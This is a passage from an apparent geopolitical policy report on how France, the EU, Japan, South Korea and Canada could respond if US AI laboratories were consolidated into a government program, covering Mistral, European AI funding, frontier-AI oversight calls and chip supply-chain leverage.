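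French law offers only partial protection against the American program hiring away Mistral's staff. The economy minister can review the purchase of part of a company's business, which might cover a license that came with the staff, but can't review a resignation. Mistral can enforce a reasonable ban on joining competitors, but only if it pays the former employee while the ban lasts. Washington's own rules might restrict hiring more than France could, because a program that admitted only American citizens would have to make an exception for nearly every researcher it wanted from Paris.

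Restricting chip exports would put pressure on Mistral more slowly. In March 2026 Mistral borrowed $830 million for a data center south of Paris with about 13,800 Nvidia chips. An export ban would not disable those chips, but Mistral would have trouble replacing them or building a larger cluster for its next models.

The Biden administration's January 2025 rule on AI chips and model weights would have let ten EU members, including France, Germany and the Netherlands, buy American AI chips freely and capped sales to the other 17. The Trump administration dropped the rule before it took effect. A consolidated program could revive a similar division, and the favored governments would then risk losing their access to chips by helping Mistral.

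American cloud companies also sell access to Mistral's models. If Washington ordered them to stop, Mistral would lose some foreign customers, but it could still serve Europeans from its own data centers. Its open-weight models would keep running on any computer that already had them. American investors own shares in Mistral, so they would have to find buyers to get their money back. Washington could bar them from investing more, as it already does with some Chinese AI companies. Either measure would do more harm to Mistral's future models than to the ones its customers already use.

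### Frontier developer or fast follower

European models were six to twelve months behind American and Chinese ones in late 2025, according to *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI*, a report by RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations (Negele, Juijn et al., 2025). Mistral's claims for Large 3, released that December, were consistent with this. The company pointed out that Large 3 ranked second among open models that answer without a long reasoning step, on a public leaderboard where users vote for the better of two answers. It ranked sixth among all open models. Mistral trained it on 3,000 Nvidia chips, few by the standards of the American laboratories.

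Large 4 followed in October 2026. Mistral therefore still builds large general models, which several European companies have stopped doing. But a fast follower has to stay a steady distance behind the leaders, and one release isn't enough to show that Mistral can. Based on the evidence from 2025, Mistral was a follower, and it would have to close most of a year's gap to count as a frontier developer.

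Staying slightly behind the leading AI companies is cheaper than leading, but it gets more expensive every year. Negele and colleagues estimate that training compute has grown about fivefold a year and that better methods cut the compute needed for a given result by about two-thirds a year. A company can therefore match last year's best model with roughly a third of the compute originally used. But to stay only a year behind, it has to expand its own compute as fast as the leaders do. The Centre for Future Generations expects the largest training runs to cost more than a billion dollars by 2027, about half of what Mistral raised in its 2025 round.

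Mistral can serve most of its customers without matching the best American model. A bank or ministry may choose Mistral because it can run the model on its own computers, under European law, and have Mistral's engineers adapt it. If a consolidated US program withdrew its models from Europe, Mistral would gain many such customers at once, including some who would have preferred an American product. It would then compete mainly with Chinese open-weight models, several of which were ahead of Mistral Large 3.

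### What Europe is paying for

European announcements mix money that governments have committed with private pledges, budget proposals and estimates of economic benefit. The table lists each separately, as of December 2026.

| Project | Amount | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| EU supercomputers and "AI factories" | About €10 billion, 2021–2027 | Committed; many machines already running |
| French national AI strategy | About €2.5 billion | Committed under the France 2030 investment plan |
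| European Future AI Initiative, private share | About €800 million over five years | Pledged, partly in computing time and engineering |
| European Future AI Initiative, public share | 100 million hours of chip time a year for five years | Under study |
| AI gigafactories | About €20 billion in the original plan, much of it private | Call for projects opened in July 2026 |
| European Competitiveness Fund | About €409 billion for many industries, 2028–2034 | Proposed; under negotiation |
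| Dedicated AI budget for 2028–2034 | No figure | Called for by founders and scientists |

The committed money mostly pays for shared research computers. The largest, JUPITER in western Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips. Scientists in many fields use it, so no company can count on having the whole machine for months to train one model.

The gigafactories are meant to fill that gap, with around 100,000 advanced chips each. The Commission opened the competition to build them on 30 July (Euronews, *L'UE lance un appel à projet pour sept gigafactories d'IA*, 2026). Companies are supposed to supply most of the capital, so the program depends on investors believing that enough customers will rent the chips. Because most of the chips would be American, Europeans would control who used a gigafactory's computers but not whether they could buy more.

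In February 2025 Macron announced €109 billion of investment in AI in France, but nearly all of it was private, and much of it came from Emirati and Canadian investors who wanted to build data centers. The investment shows that French nuclear electricity attracts foreign investors, but it gives the state little say over what anyone trains there. In a December post reproduced by enikos.gr, Macron wrote that France had reserved 25 gigawatts of power for data-center projects, while existing ones had 0.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Electricity is therefore a smaller obstacle in France than in Germany, though someone would still have to pay for the chips.

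#### The European Future AI Initiative

The newest project is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Finland and Luxembourg launched in Paris on 2 December with the Commission's support. The French presidency's announcement, *L'Europe lance EFAI* (Élysée, 2026), called it a historic public-private initiative for sovereign AI research. EFAI appears to have grown out of the "Frontier AI Initiative" that France, Germany and the Commission announced in late 2025.

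The plan is for a nonprofit laboratory with more than €1 billion of resources in its first phase. According to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI*, the private partners' €800 million combines cash, computing time and engineering help. The announcement did not specify how much of it is cash. The founding partners include Schwarz Digits, the computing arm of a German supermarket group, and AMD, an American chipmaker. A US export order could therefore stop part of the contribution to a laboratory meant to reduce dependence on the United States.

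The public contribution would be computing time. A hundred million hours a year equals about 11,400 chips running day and night, less than half the number in JUPITER and slightly fewer than in Mistral's data center near Paris. At a rough rental price of €2 an hour, that time would be worth €200 million a year, more than the private partners' average of €160 million. But as Libnanews points out, its value for demanding experiments depends on whether the laboratory can use enough processors together. Hours spread over machines in seven countries would suit many small projects better than one large model.

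The laboratory will work on models of the physical world, new learning methods, simulation and tools for science. It does not plan to build a European substitute for ChatGPT either. According to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*, it is expected to start work in the second quarter of 2027. Europe could be early to the next generation of frontier AI if one of these lines of research replaced today's language models. Otherwise, the laboratory will have done useful science, but hospitals, for example, could not use its work to replace American models if the US cut off access.

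#### Eight companies and a letter

On the same day, Macron and the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, presented a second agreement, in which eight companies (Airbus, ASML, BMW, Ericsson, Mistral, Nokia, SAP and Siemens) promised to cooperate on AI projects. Mistral and ASML will develop computing capacity for advanced models, according to HotNews.ro's *„Urgența” situației cu care se confruntă europenii*, which drew on Agence France-Presse. Airbus, ASML, BMW and Siemens will set up chip design centers. Mistral will also work with Airbus on new aircraft and with BMW and Siemens on car design and safety simulation.

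The French presidency estimated that the projects could add as much as €150 billion a year to Europe's economy by 2030–2035, but the companies did not promise to spend that amount. Another 80 firms presented about 30 projects worth more than €3 billion. The Commission is also preparing a European technology sovereignty fund, which could buy stakes in AI, chip and satellite companies. The fund could replace American shareholders in Mistral's next funding round or bid against an American offer.

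Mistral may benefit most from its customers. Unlike CII, the French computer maker that never won over the big private banks, Mistral is already working with an aircraft maker, a carmaker and an engineering group before any cut-off. These companies want AI for specific industrial tasks, where their own data matters a great deal and a model a few months behind the best may be good enough.

On 18 November, 59 founders and scientists from all 27 member states asked for much more in an open letter calling for a dedicated AI budget within the EU's 2028–2034 spending plan. The signatories include the heads of the AI companies ElevenLabs and DeepL and the scientist Yann LeCun. They wrote that "we cannot win a heavyweight fight with featherweight budgets", but they named no sum, according to IO+'s *LeCun, ElevenLabs, DeepL urge EU to put AI in the next budget* (2026). They also asked for a single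 set of company rules across the EU, investment of pension savings in young companies, new research institutes, and government purchases from European AI providers. Several of these measures would cost little public money, though they might be harder to get through 27 national parliaments than a subsidy.

### Decisions among 27 governments

The EU's long-term budget needs the agreement of every member state and the consent of the European Parliament. A government that cares little about AI can hold out for farm subsidies or regional aid. Anything left out of the final deal will be hard to add before 2035, as the founders warned. By then, a new American program could have formed, announced its access rules and trained several generations of models.

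Governments also want a share of the projects they fund. In 2025 the Commission planned four gigafactories, then up to five. Sixteen countries responded with 76 proposals, and the 2026 call was for seven gigafactories. More sites may mean more computing, but if the same money is spread across them, each will be smaller, and developers training frontier models need as many chips as possible working together.

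The EFAI governments avoided some of this by starting with seven countries and allowing others to join later. They still have to follow national procedures, set up a legal consortium to pool their computing time, and agree on how many hours each country will supply. Super Express' *Powstanie europejskie laboratorium AI. Polska dołącza do technologicznej szarży* quotes the Polish deputy digital minister, Dariusz Standerski, as saying that membership gives Poland a part in discussions about the future of European AI. That is a sensible reason to join, but if every member wants to influence the research program, the laboratory's director will struggle to put most of the computing into one project.

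Negele and colleagues also argue that the EU's reliance on consensus slows it in a crisis, and that national governments hold many of the relevant powers, including defense and intelligence, but have no clear way to use them together. They found the Commission's AI programs scattered across several departments with little coordination.

Europe can move faster after a large enough shock. In July 2020, within months of the pandemic's arrival, EU leaders agreed to borrow €750 billion for a recovery fund. The first large payments did not go out until August 2021 because every member state had to ratify the borrowing. Lasting exclusion from American AI might produce a similar agreement, but the first chips would probably arrive a year or more after the cut-off, and only if Washington or another supplier agreed to sell them.

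### Build, buy or prepare

Negele and colleagues warn that Europe is heading for a choice between deep dependence on foreign AI and economic and strategic decline. They think AI that matches people at most economically useful mental work could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, or earlier. At the end of 2025, Europe had about 5 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, compared with roughly 75 percent in the United States, and EU start-ups attracted 6 percent of global venture funding for AI.

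They recommend that the Commission's president order a study, not that Europe immediately build a rival. A politically powerful figure would lead the study, which would be modeled on Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness. It would determine which capabilities Europe can buy from partners and which it must control itself, since both premature investment and a failure to secure access could be very damaging. The weakness of this proposal is the time it would take. The study would be ready within months, but governments can be slow to act on good advice. Two years after Draghi published his report, the founders were still asking for some of the same reforms.

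The Centre for Future Generations has since gone further, proposing twenty policies that it tested against five possible futures. The most ambitious is a jointly governed "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory, which would train sovereign models and include Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and India. The center also wants a high-security European data center, which would help Mistral protect its weights from theft. It warns governments against adopting only the policies they like, because the policies depend on one another. That condition is hard to meet, especially since the center rates the political chances of its first proposal, a unified capital market, as low.

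None of the five futures involves the American laboratories merging under their government. The two closest are one in which a few firms dominate and one in which the United States and China race while pressing Europe to pick a side. A consolidated program would combine the two, leaving a single supplier that also had a strategic reason to refuse to sell.

The case for buying access uses the same figures. If Europe has a twentieth of the world's AI computing, it could spend tens of billions and still produce models its own companies would rather not use. American models are available now, and a factory that adopts one this year gains more than a factory that waits for a European equivalent. Paul Röttger's June proposal for contracts backed by trade threats rests on the same reasoning.

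Recent trouble in the American industry gives buyers another argument. In *The AI Storm* (2026), a policy brief from CSDS, a Brussels university research center, Antonio Calcara points to doubts that the huge investments in data centers will pay off and to growing opposition among American voters. Europe would share any losses if it had copied those investments. He wants Europe to concentrate on the parts of AI where its industry is strong and to keep investing in the other parts to reduce its dependence gradually. His plan resembles what the eight companies agreed nine days later.

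Buying AI from American companies is a good policy as long as several of them compete for European customers. A European government that dislikes OpenAI's terms can go to Google or Anthropic, and the competition keeps prices down. A merger would end that competition, leaving the government with one American seller and only Mistral or a Chinese developer as alternatives.

This is a reason to pay for Mistral even while buying American models. France would need Mistral only to be good enough that Europe could refuse a bad offer. Present spending may be enough to keep such a company in business, with help from its private customers and existing data center. But it isn't enough to replace the American models in cyberdefense, where European agencies had the most to lose in June.

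### A call for control

Some European governments have also tried to influence American laboratories' behavior without joining or competing with them. On 16 September Ursula von der Leyen called for pacing the development of frontier models (Euronews, *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models*, 2026). Five days later she signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which the leaders of Finland and Norway had organized. By the next day leaders and ministers from 21 countries had joined her, including Germany, Canada, Spain, the Netherlands and Australia.

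The signatories want companies to accept mandatory testing before release and to give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They want governments to share reports of serious incidents and to explore an international institution that could set standards, verify compliance, and convene states when models pass certain thresholds. They also ask that oversight not widen the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits, but they don't address the problem of exclusion more directly than that.

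The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed the frontier AI control call published by the Dutch government, so most of the countries that build the leading models were missing (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). The call is not binding, creates no agency and sets no thresholds (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026). Because its signatories gave up nothing, the call is weak evidence of what they would give up to get inspections.

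Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* noted France's absence in its headline. Seven weeks later Macron produced his own text, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). Its signatories promised independent evaluations of advanced models, results in a common format and better warnings of serious incidents. Only six states signed: France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. The leaders of Britain and Japan joined the video meeting where it was agreed but did not sign, and the EU had no official representative there, according to Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي*.

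OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed Macron's Paris Call and promised mechanisms for shutting their systems down. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the agreement lacked effective enforcement (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the meeting, but the US government did not sign. A merger of the American laboratories would undermine the companies' promises, just as it would undermine Burnham's pact.

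The EU's AI Act is a stronger instrument. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers of the most capable general-purpose models up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover if they fail to assess and reduce serious risks. But the law applies to models offered in the EU and exempts AI used only for defense or national security. A consolidated program that sold to Europeans would have to deal with the Commission's inspectors. If it kept its best models for American agencies instead, it would not, and Europe would lose both access to those models and most of its power to demand safety tests.

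## Japan, South Korea and Canada: how dependence on American defense shapes the choice

France has its own nuclear weapons and no American bases on its soil when it decides what to do about Mistral. Japan and South Korea have no nuclear weapons, and the United States keeps about 55,000 troops in Japan and 28,500 in South Korea. Canada hosts few American troops, but it has guarded North American airspace with the United States since the 1950s through a joint command, NORAD. If a consolidated US program left these three countries out, their leaders would have to consider their defense ties with the United States as well as AI when deciding how to respond.

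### What an ally risks by defying Washington

If an excluded government retaliated, it might lose some American protection as well as access to the program's models. A president annoyed by a dispute over AI could recall a brigade, delay a missile delivery, share less intelligence, or sound less committed to defending the ally. Officials in Tokyo and Seoul would consider these risks even if he never threatened them.

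The expected harm from defying Washington is the chance that it cuts its protection, multiplied by the damage that would follow. For a country within range of North Korean missiles, that damage is so great that even a small chance of it can outweigh the certain loss of access to American AI models. A government that relies heavily on American forces would therefore probably protest its exclusion quietly, join American-led schemes when invited, and present its own AI program as a help to the alliance. Faced with the same exclusion, a government that relies on them less could blame Washington openly and look for other partners.

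Dependence can also push an ally toward building its own technology, since it has more to lose if its protector leaves. South Korea began secret nuclear work in the early 1970s after Richard Nixon withdrew one of the two American divisions there, but Washington was able to stop the work because South Korea still depended on it for defense.

Washington's power over its allies also has limits. American bases in Japan serve US strategy against China, so closing them would hurt the United States too. Japanese leaders might doubt that any president would close them in a dispute over a language model.

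### Japan's program for robots and factories

On 30 June 2026, the day Lutnick lifted the ban on Anthropic's models, Japan's industry minister, Ryosei Akazawa, announced subsidies for Noetra, a new company led by SoftBank, Sony, NEC and Honda. Asia Times reports that Noetra will receive ¥387.3 billion ($2.4 billion) this fiscal year and about ¥1 trillion ($6.1 billion) over five years. The full amount depends on results, according to Ekonomist's *Japonya 2040 hedefini açıkladı*.

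Noetra will build what Japanese officials call physical AI, which is AI for robots and other machines. It does not aim to compete with OpenAI. Akazawa wants Noetra to use Japan's unusually large supply of data from factories, elder care, disaster response and the dismantling of the Fukushima nuclear plant. A Jiji Press dispatch, *Japan to Provide Aid for Domestic AI Development Project*, describes the ministry's goal as catching up with the United States and China, but only in this narrower field. Noetra plans to start with a reasoning model strong in Japanese. It wants a model that handles text, images, video and sound by fiscal 2028, and one that understands physical space by fiscal 2030.

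Noetra's president, Hironobu Tamba, also warned that a factory could stop if foreign laws or international events suddenly restricted the AI running its production line. At a launch event in July, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi said that reliance on foreign AI had caused problems for developers in Japan, according to GENIAC (2026), the government's support program for AI developers. Neither named the United States. Jensen Huang, the head of the American chipmaker Nvidia, urged Japan at the same event not to outsource its "national intellectual capital". His advice also benefits Nvidia, which gains a large customer.

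That customer will depend on American hardware. Noetra plans a data center with about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin chips, roughly twice as many chips as Mistral has near Paris. Construction starts in April 2027, and the site should open in June 2028. Verdict's *Nvidia and Noetra join Japan in launching national AI infrastructure* reports that the processors and networking equipment will also come from Nvidia. IDC's *Japan’s National AI Infrastructure* (2026) discusses the project under the heading "A Sovereignty Built on Dependence". If Washington stopped chip exports before the site opened, Noetra could still use the computers it plans to rent from providers in Japan, but it would lose the machines meant for its larger models.

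Japan is also paying for a domestic chip industry. By 2025 the government had committed about ¥1.7 trillion to Rapidus, more than it plans to give Noetra. Rapidus hopes to begin mass production of advanced chips in Hokkaido in 2027. But it manufactures other companies' designs and developed its process with IBM, so an American export order might also apply to it. Preferred Networks, a Tokyo company, designs its own AI processors and expects the next generation in 2027. These efforts could eventually meet part of Japan's needs, but they can't yet replace a large purchase of Nvidia chips.

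Preferred Networks also makes PLaMo, a language model trained on Japanese data, and is developing military and infrastructure technology with Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, the country's largest defense contractor. GENIAC has given smaller developers computing power since February 2024, and METI, the industry ministry, lists 16 projects in the current round. Such models could reduce the effect of a cut-off on government offices and companies that mainly need good Japanese.

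Sakana AI, which two former Google researchers helped to found, offers a different way to avoid depending on one supplier. Its Fugu service, released during the June ban, divides a task among several language models and combines their work. Sakana claims that Fugu beats Fable 5 at some planning and coding tasks. It is also slow, and by one assessment costs up to five times as much as Claude Opus 4.8. A service like this protects customers when one American developer becomes unavailable, but it would help much less if Washington had merged the developers.

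### SoftBank's stake and Japan's agreements with Washington

The largest Japanese investment in AI is SoftBank's stake in OpenAI, a California company. SoftBank Group's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026) announced another $30 billion, which would bring SoftBank's total investment to $64.6 billion and its stake to about 13 percent. SoftBank paid the last $10 billion on 1 October, according to *SoftBank Quartalszahlen*, a German report on its results. SoftBank has put more than ten times as much into OpenAI as the Japanese government plans to give Noetra. Its telecom subsidiary is also one of Noetra's four core members, and Tamba is a senior executive there.

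SoftBank has also promised to help build $500 billion worth of American data centers under the Stargate project, with OpenAI, Oracle and an Abu Dhabi fund. Japanese money would help pay for computers that a consolidated program might take over. But SoftBank is a private investor, and its 13 percent stake in OpenAI gives the Japanese government no right to the company's models. Japan would need a separate agreement to turn that spending into a recognized share in the program.

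A merger could also lead SoftBank to lobby for Washington's terms. In February an analyst put OpenAI at about 30 percent of SoftBank's net asset value, according to Business Standard's *SoftBank returns to profit in Q3 as OpenAI bet drives valuation boost*, and SoftBank has invested much more in OpenAI since. SoftBank would want a smooth takeover if the US government offered OpenAI's shareholders a good price. If the price were bad, it would ask Tokyo for help, and Takaichi would have to decide how hard to press the United States, which Japan relies on for its defense.

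Her government has tied its AI policy closely to Washington's. In the *Memorandum of Cooperation Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal* (Cabinet Office of Japan, 2025), the two governments agreed to promote exports of Japanese and American AI together, enforce and strengthen controls on sensitive technology, and have their AI testing institutes work together. The memorandum is not legally binding, commits neither side to spend money, and does not promise that Japan will keep its access to American models. Less than eight months after officials signed it, Lutnick's order covered Japanese users along with everyone else.

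The White House announced the memorandum alongside faster deliveries of air-to-air missiles for Japan's F-35 fighters, ExecutiveGov reported. This means that the same people negotiate both, so a quarrel over AI would involve the people who negotiate missile deliveries. It doesn't show that Japan got the missiles in return for cooperation on technology, since leaders usually announce many things at a summit. In March 2026 the two governments added a computing agreement between an American national laboratory, Japan's RIKEN institute, Fujitsu and Nvidia, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

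Japan's behavior is close to what the theory predicts. It is building a modest backup in a field where it does not challenge the American laboratories. The backup uses American chips, and an American chief executive has appeared on stage for it. If the US excluded Japan from its program, Japan would probably give Noetra more money and ask privately for access.

### South Korea's elimination contest

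South Korea has the more ambitious program, although it depends at least as heavily on American forces. In June 2025 its government announced a contest to build a domestic foundation model, a large general model that other companies can adapt. SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, describes the project as an attempt at a frontier model and calls South Korea the clear leader in sovereign AI.

The science ministry chose five teams that August, led by Naver Cloud, Upstage, SK Telecom, NC AI and LG AI Research. It offered them chips, data and help with recruiting, and planned to eliminate one team every six months, according to The Asia Business Daily's *High Scores for In-House Model Development and Open Source Policies*. Each team had to develop its own model instead of adapting a foreign one.

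In January 2026 the ministry dropped two teams instead of one (The Korea Times, *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race*, 2026). NC AI scored too low. Naver, which runs the country's leading search engine, failed the originality test because its model reused a component from the Chinese company Alibaba. The ministry then opened a fourth spot to new applicants and the teams it had just eliminated, Digital Today reported. Motif Technologies, which had missed selection in 2025, won that spot.

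Motif was eliminated in the second evaluation on 18 August. Benchmarks counted for 40 points, expert judgments for 35 and user ratings for 25, and Motif lost narrowly, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Motif Scores High on AAII Benchmark but Eliminated in Second Evaluation* (2026). It had the highest score of the four teams, 47, on an index that the testing company Artificial Analysis compiles from many benchmarks. Han and Kim (2026) found that it also did well with the experts, so the user ratings probably led to its elimination. This is a reasonable way to choose a model that Koreans will use, but an odd one if the aim is to reach the frontier.

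LG, SK Telecom and Upstage remain in the contest. After the result, LG talked about a flagship-scale model, and all three welcomed the goal of frontier-grade performance (The Asia Business Daily, *LG, SKT, and Upstage Advance in IAFM Phase 2*, 2026). The contest has produced several capable developers in a year, but the ministry was less confident than they were. According to Money Today (2026), it was considering a major restructuring of the project because Korean models were so far behind the best foreign ones.

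South Korea has more money available for AI than the contest has used. President Lee Jae-myung's government proposed ₩10.1 trillion (about $7 billion) for AI in the 2026 budget, roughly three times the 2025 figure, to cover chips, models and the use of AI in factories, public services, research and education. In the summer of 2026, the government also announced record public and private investment in data centers and chip production, which Ekonomist put at hundreds of billions of dollars over several years. Much of this will go into factories that make chips for foreign customers.

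The prize for the three remaining teams is 1,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Government* (2026). Even if each team gets that many, Mistral's data center has more than four times as many chips as the three would have combined. In October 2025 Nvidia agreed to supply more than 260,000 chips to South Korea's government and largest companies over several years, so the country's plans also depend on American hardware.

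South Korea would still withstand a chip cut-off better than Japan or Canada. Two Korean companies design chips for running finished models: Rebellions and FuriosaAI, which reportedly turned down an $800 million offer from Meta in 2025. Samsung can make advanced chips in South Korea. Korean hospitals and ministries could therefore keep using Korean models and slowly add domestic hardware. Training the next generation of models would be much harder, because the three teams have built their work around Nvidia's chips and software.

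South Korea signed its own technology deal with Washington in the same week as Japan. Neither deal is legally binding, McKenzie (2025) reported in *US Signs Tech Deals with Japan and South Korea*. BowerGroupAsia, a consultancy, concluded in *Trump Embraces Japan and Korea AI Tech Stacks and Investment Commitments* that the deals bring both countries' industrial spending closer to American goals on China.

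Both countries were also founding signatories of Pax Silica, a US-led agreement on AI supply chains from December 2025. It had 25 signatories by August 2026, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026). South Korea is trying to build models that compete with American ones while cooperating with the United States on almost everything else, including the chips it uses to train those models.

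### Canada's search for other partners

The Canadian government published *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* on 4 June 2026, eight days before Lutnick's letter to Anthropic. The strategy called for computing that does not depend on platforms a foreign government can restrict or withdraw. It also warned that "hegemons and hyperscalers", meaning dominant states and giant cloud companies, control AI, and that other countries risk becoming subordinate to them. Mark Carney had used the same phrase at Davos in January, in a speech urging middle powers (states other than the United States and China with real economic or technical weight) to act together.

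Canada's AI strategy contains more than C$2 billion (US$1.4 billion) of spending, some of it announced earlier, according to Global Government Forum's *Canada publishes new national AI strategy with focus on trust and sovereignty* (2026). Smaller companies will get C$700 million worth of subsidised computing. A C$500 million fund will invest in Canadian technology companies and can buy shares in them for the state. Most of the rest will help businesses adopt AI and hospitals share data. The government is also spending over C$2 billion from earlier budgets on computing, and wants a public supercomputer by 2031. This spending is not enough for a frontier program, and the government does not propose one. Its "build, partner, buy" approach is to build important capabilities at home where possible and otherwise work with allies or buy what is on the market.

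Cohere, founded in Toronto in 2019, is the main Canadian developer. It sells language models to companies and governments, including customers that want to run them on their own secure computers. In August 2025 the federal government signed an agreement with Cohere to explore using its models in public services (Government of Canada, *Canada partners with Cohere to accelerate world-leading artificial intelligence*, 2025).

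The strategy describes Cohere as one of only a handful of frontier model companies, which is too generous. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) defines a frontier developer as one that has trained a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, the threshold in California law. Outside estimates put both Cohere and Mistral below that. But a ministry that wants to summarise confidential files may care more about where a model runs than whether its developer meets this threshold.

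Germany is Canada's most important partner in this. In February 2026 the two countries launched the Sovereign Technology Alliance to use common AI models, share computing, help companies find capital and agree on how to test AI. Canada wants to add more members and open public contracts to their companies. Cohere's tie-up with Aleph Alpha, a German company that sells AI to businesses and public bodies, gives the alliance a commercial side. Larger shared demand could help Cohere pay for better models and would give Berlin a reason to object if an American program tried to buy Cohere or hire away its staff.

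Carney has looked for partners elsewhere too. Canada has signed 20 economic and defense partnerships in a year, 11 of which cover AI, and is arranging technology cooperation with Australia and India. The strategy lists foreign partners in Europe, the Indo-Pacific and the Middle East, but not the United States. *Canada bids to lead middle powers in AI sovereignty race* (Djuric, 2026) described the strategy as a bet that Canada can move away from American technology. *As Trump’s America goes it alone on AI* (McElroy, 2026) suggested that Carney was touring Europe in September to look for a way around American dominance.

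Canada also signed both of that autumn's calls for stronger control of frontier AI, the Finnish-led one and Macron's, while Japan signed neither. Canada was only a guest at the founding of Pax Silica, according to the Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica*. Still, Carney hasn't broken with Washington. At the G7 summit, during the ban, he agreed that the United States could lead a coalition on AI.

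Canada's program is best understood as an attempt to gain bargaining power, and it would not survive long without American chips. According to the country's strategy, AI chips are made almost entirely offshore, and its planned data centers, with a proposed 850 megawatts by 2030, would need a great many of them. Cohere is somewhat better placed because it designs models to run on very few chips, including one released in 2025 that needed only two. If it lost access to American chips, its customers could keep running its models on their existing hardware, but Cohere would fall further behind in training.

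Anton Leicht, as summarised by Schwab and colleagues, thinks pursuing sovereignty this way is misjudged and leaves countries permanently on the margins of AI development. His objection is strong if Canada expects Cohere to replace the best American models, but weaker if Canada mainly wants a usable alternative during negotiations, since an alternative can help in bargaining even if it is not as good as the American models.

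### Where the pattern fails

South Korea is the clearest problem for the theory. It has one of the strongest reasons to avoid offending Washington, yet it funds a national contest whose winners are supposed to compete with American companies. Canada is also a problem. A few years ago it would have looked like the ally least likely to hedge, because it shares a continent and an air defense command with the United States, trades heavily with it, and did not build its own bomb after Congress shut it out of atomic weapons work in 1946.

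The South Korean case makes more sense if dependence limits only what an ally does against American wishes. Washington opposed a South Korean nuclear bomb in the 1970s, but it hasn't opposed Korean language models, and an American company supplies the chips for them. South Korea also has commercial reasons to build models, since Naver has competed successfully with Google at home for years. Its military, which faces North Korea, also has reason to want AI that no foreign government can switch off.

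The threat of losing American protection is less effective against Canada. The United States would defend Canadian airspace anyway, because an attack on American cities could come through it. In 2025 Donald Trump also imposed tariffs on Canada and repeatedly called for it to become the 51st state. Canada has less reason to defer if doing so doesn't prevent such treatment. But defiance could still badly hurt Canada's trade, because about three-quarters of its exported goods went to the United States in 2024.

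The sums that Japan and South Korea have promised the United States support the idea that both governments put the relationship first. They agreed to the two largest sums in 2025, in trade deals meant to reduce American tariffs.

| Commitment | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Canada's AI strategy | More than C$2 billion (US$1.4 billion) | Computing, business adoption, health data, stakes in companies |
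| Japan's support for Noetra | About $6.1 billion over five years | Models for robots and industry |
| South Korea's proposed AI budget | About $7 billion for 2026 | AI across government and industry |
| SoftBank's investment in OpenAI | $64.6 billion | About 13 percent of the company |
| South Korea's investment pledge | $350 billion | Shipbuilding and other industries in the United States |
| Japan's investment pledge | $550 billion | Strategic industries in the United States |

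The pledges show that Japan and South Korea will pay far more to stay on good terms with Washington than they now spend on independence in AI. The pledges include loans and guarantees, and the governments made them because of tariffs, so they don't measure how much either country values American troops.

Three countries are too few to separate the effect of dependence on American defense from their other differences. Japan may have chosen robotics because it was already strong in the field. Britain and France didn't sign the Finnish-led call either, even though France hosts no American garrison. South Korea's memory chips and Japan's chipmaking inputs also give those countries bargaining power that Canada mostly lacks.

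A better test would come if Washington asked an ally to stop something it was already doing. South Korea's contest rewarded teams for releasing their models openly. A consolidated American program might lead Washington to ask Seoul to end such releases, because Chinese developers can download the models too. Seoul would then face a choice like the one over the French plutonium plant in 1976, with the alliance again at stake. It would probably agree to stop releasing new models, though Korean companies could keep improving the ones already released.

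## What allies could withhold from an American program

South Korea could withhold memory, since its factories make most of the memory in AI chips. Dutch companies supply machines for making these chips, Taiwanese companies manufacture them, and Japanese companies supply materials. An American program could not keep adding compute for long if any of the four countries cut off its supply.

These supply-chain restrictions would take effect more slowly than American limits on model access. Lutnick cut foreigners off from Anthropic's models in an evening. If an ally stopped shipping a machine or a chemical, every data center in the United States would keep running, and only expansion would be impeded. A consolidated program might also be the last American user to run short, because the government could give it first claim on the chips that still arrived and make cloud companies and carmakers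 wait.

China has shown that export restrictions can change American policy. In October 2025 it announced strict licensing for exports of rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and chipmaking. Within a month, Washington agreed to suspend for a year a new rule extending its export controls to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. Allies that tried the same would have more to lose, because unlike China they rely on American troops and intelligence.

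### Dutch lithography machines

ASML is the only company that makes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. It sold 48 in 2025, for about a third of its €33 billion revenue. The Dutch government already controls exports of the machines and has never let one go to China.

A new machine takes a year or more to reach a chip factory and then months to install, so a ban on new sales would take one to two years to reduce the supply of AI chips. Withholding spare parts and repair engineers would reduce it within months.

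Most of ASML's EUV lithography machines are in Taiwan and South Korea, where factories make chips for American designers such as Nvidia. The Dutch could seriously harm a US program only by also hurting those factories and everyone who relies on their chips, including Mistral. Germany has the same leverage because Zeiss makes the machines' mirrors and Trumpf makes their lasers.

ASML makes part of the EUV light source in San Diego, and Washington could forbid that part to leave the country. But this would stop ASML from building machines and make the shortage worse. Because American export rules can only block foreign sales, Washington would need a threat from outside the supply chain to force deliveries, such as tariffs or reduced military help. In 2025 the Commerce Department also agreed to put up to $150 million into xLight, an American start-up developing a new light source that could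 replace ASML's, though chipmakers would still need the rest of ASML's machine.

### Taiwanese chip fabrication

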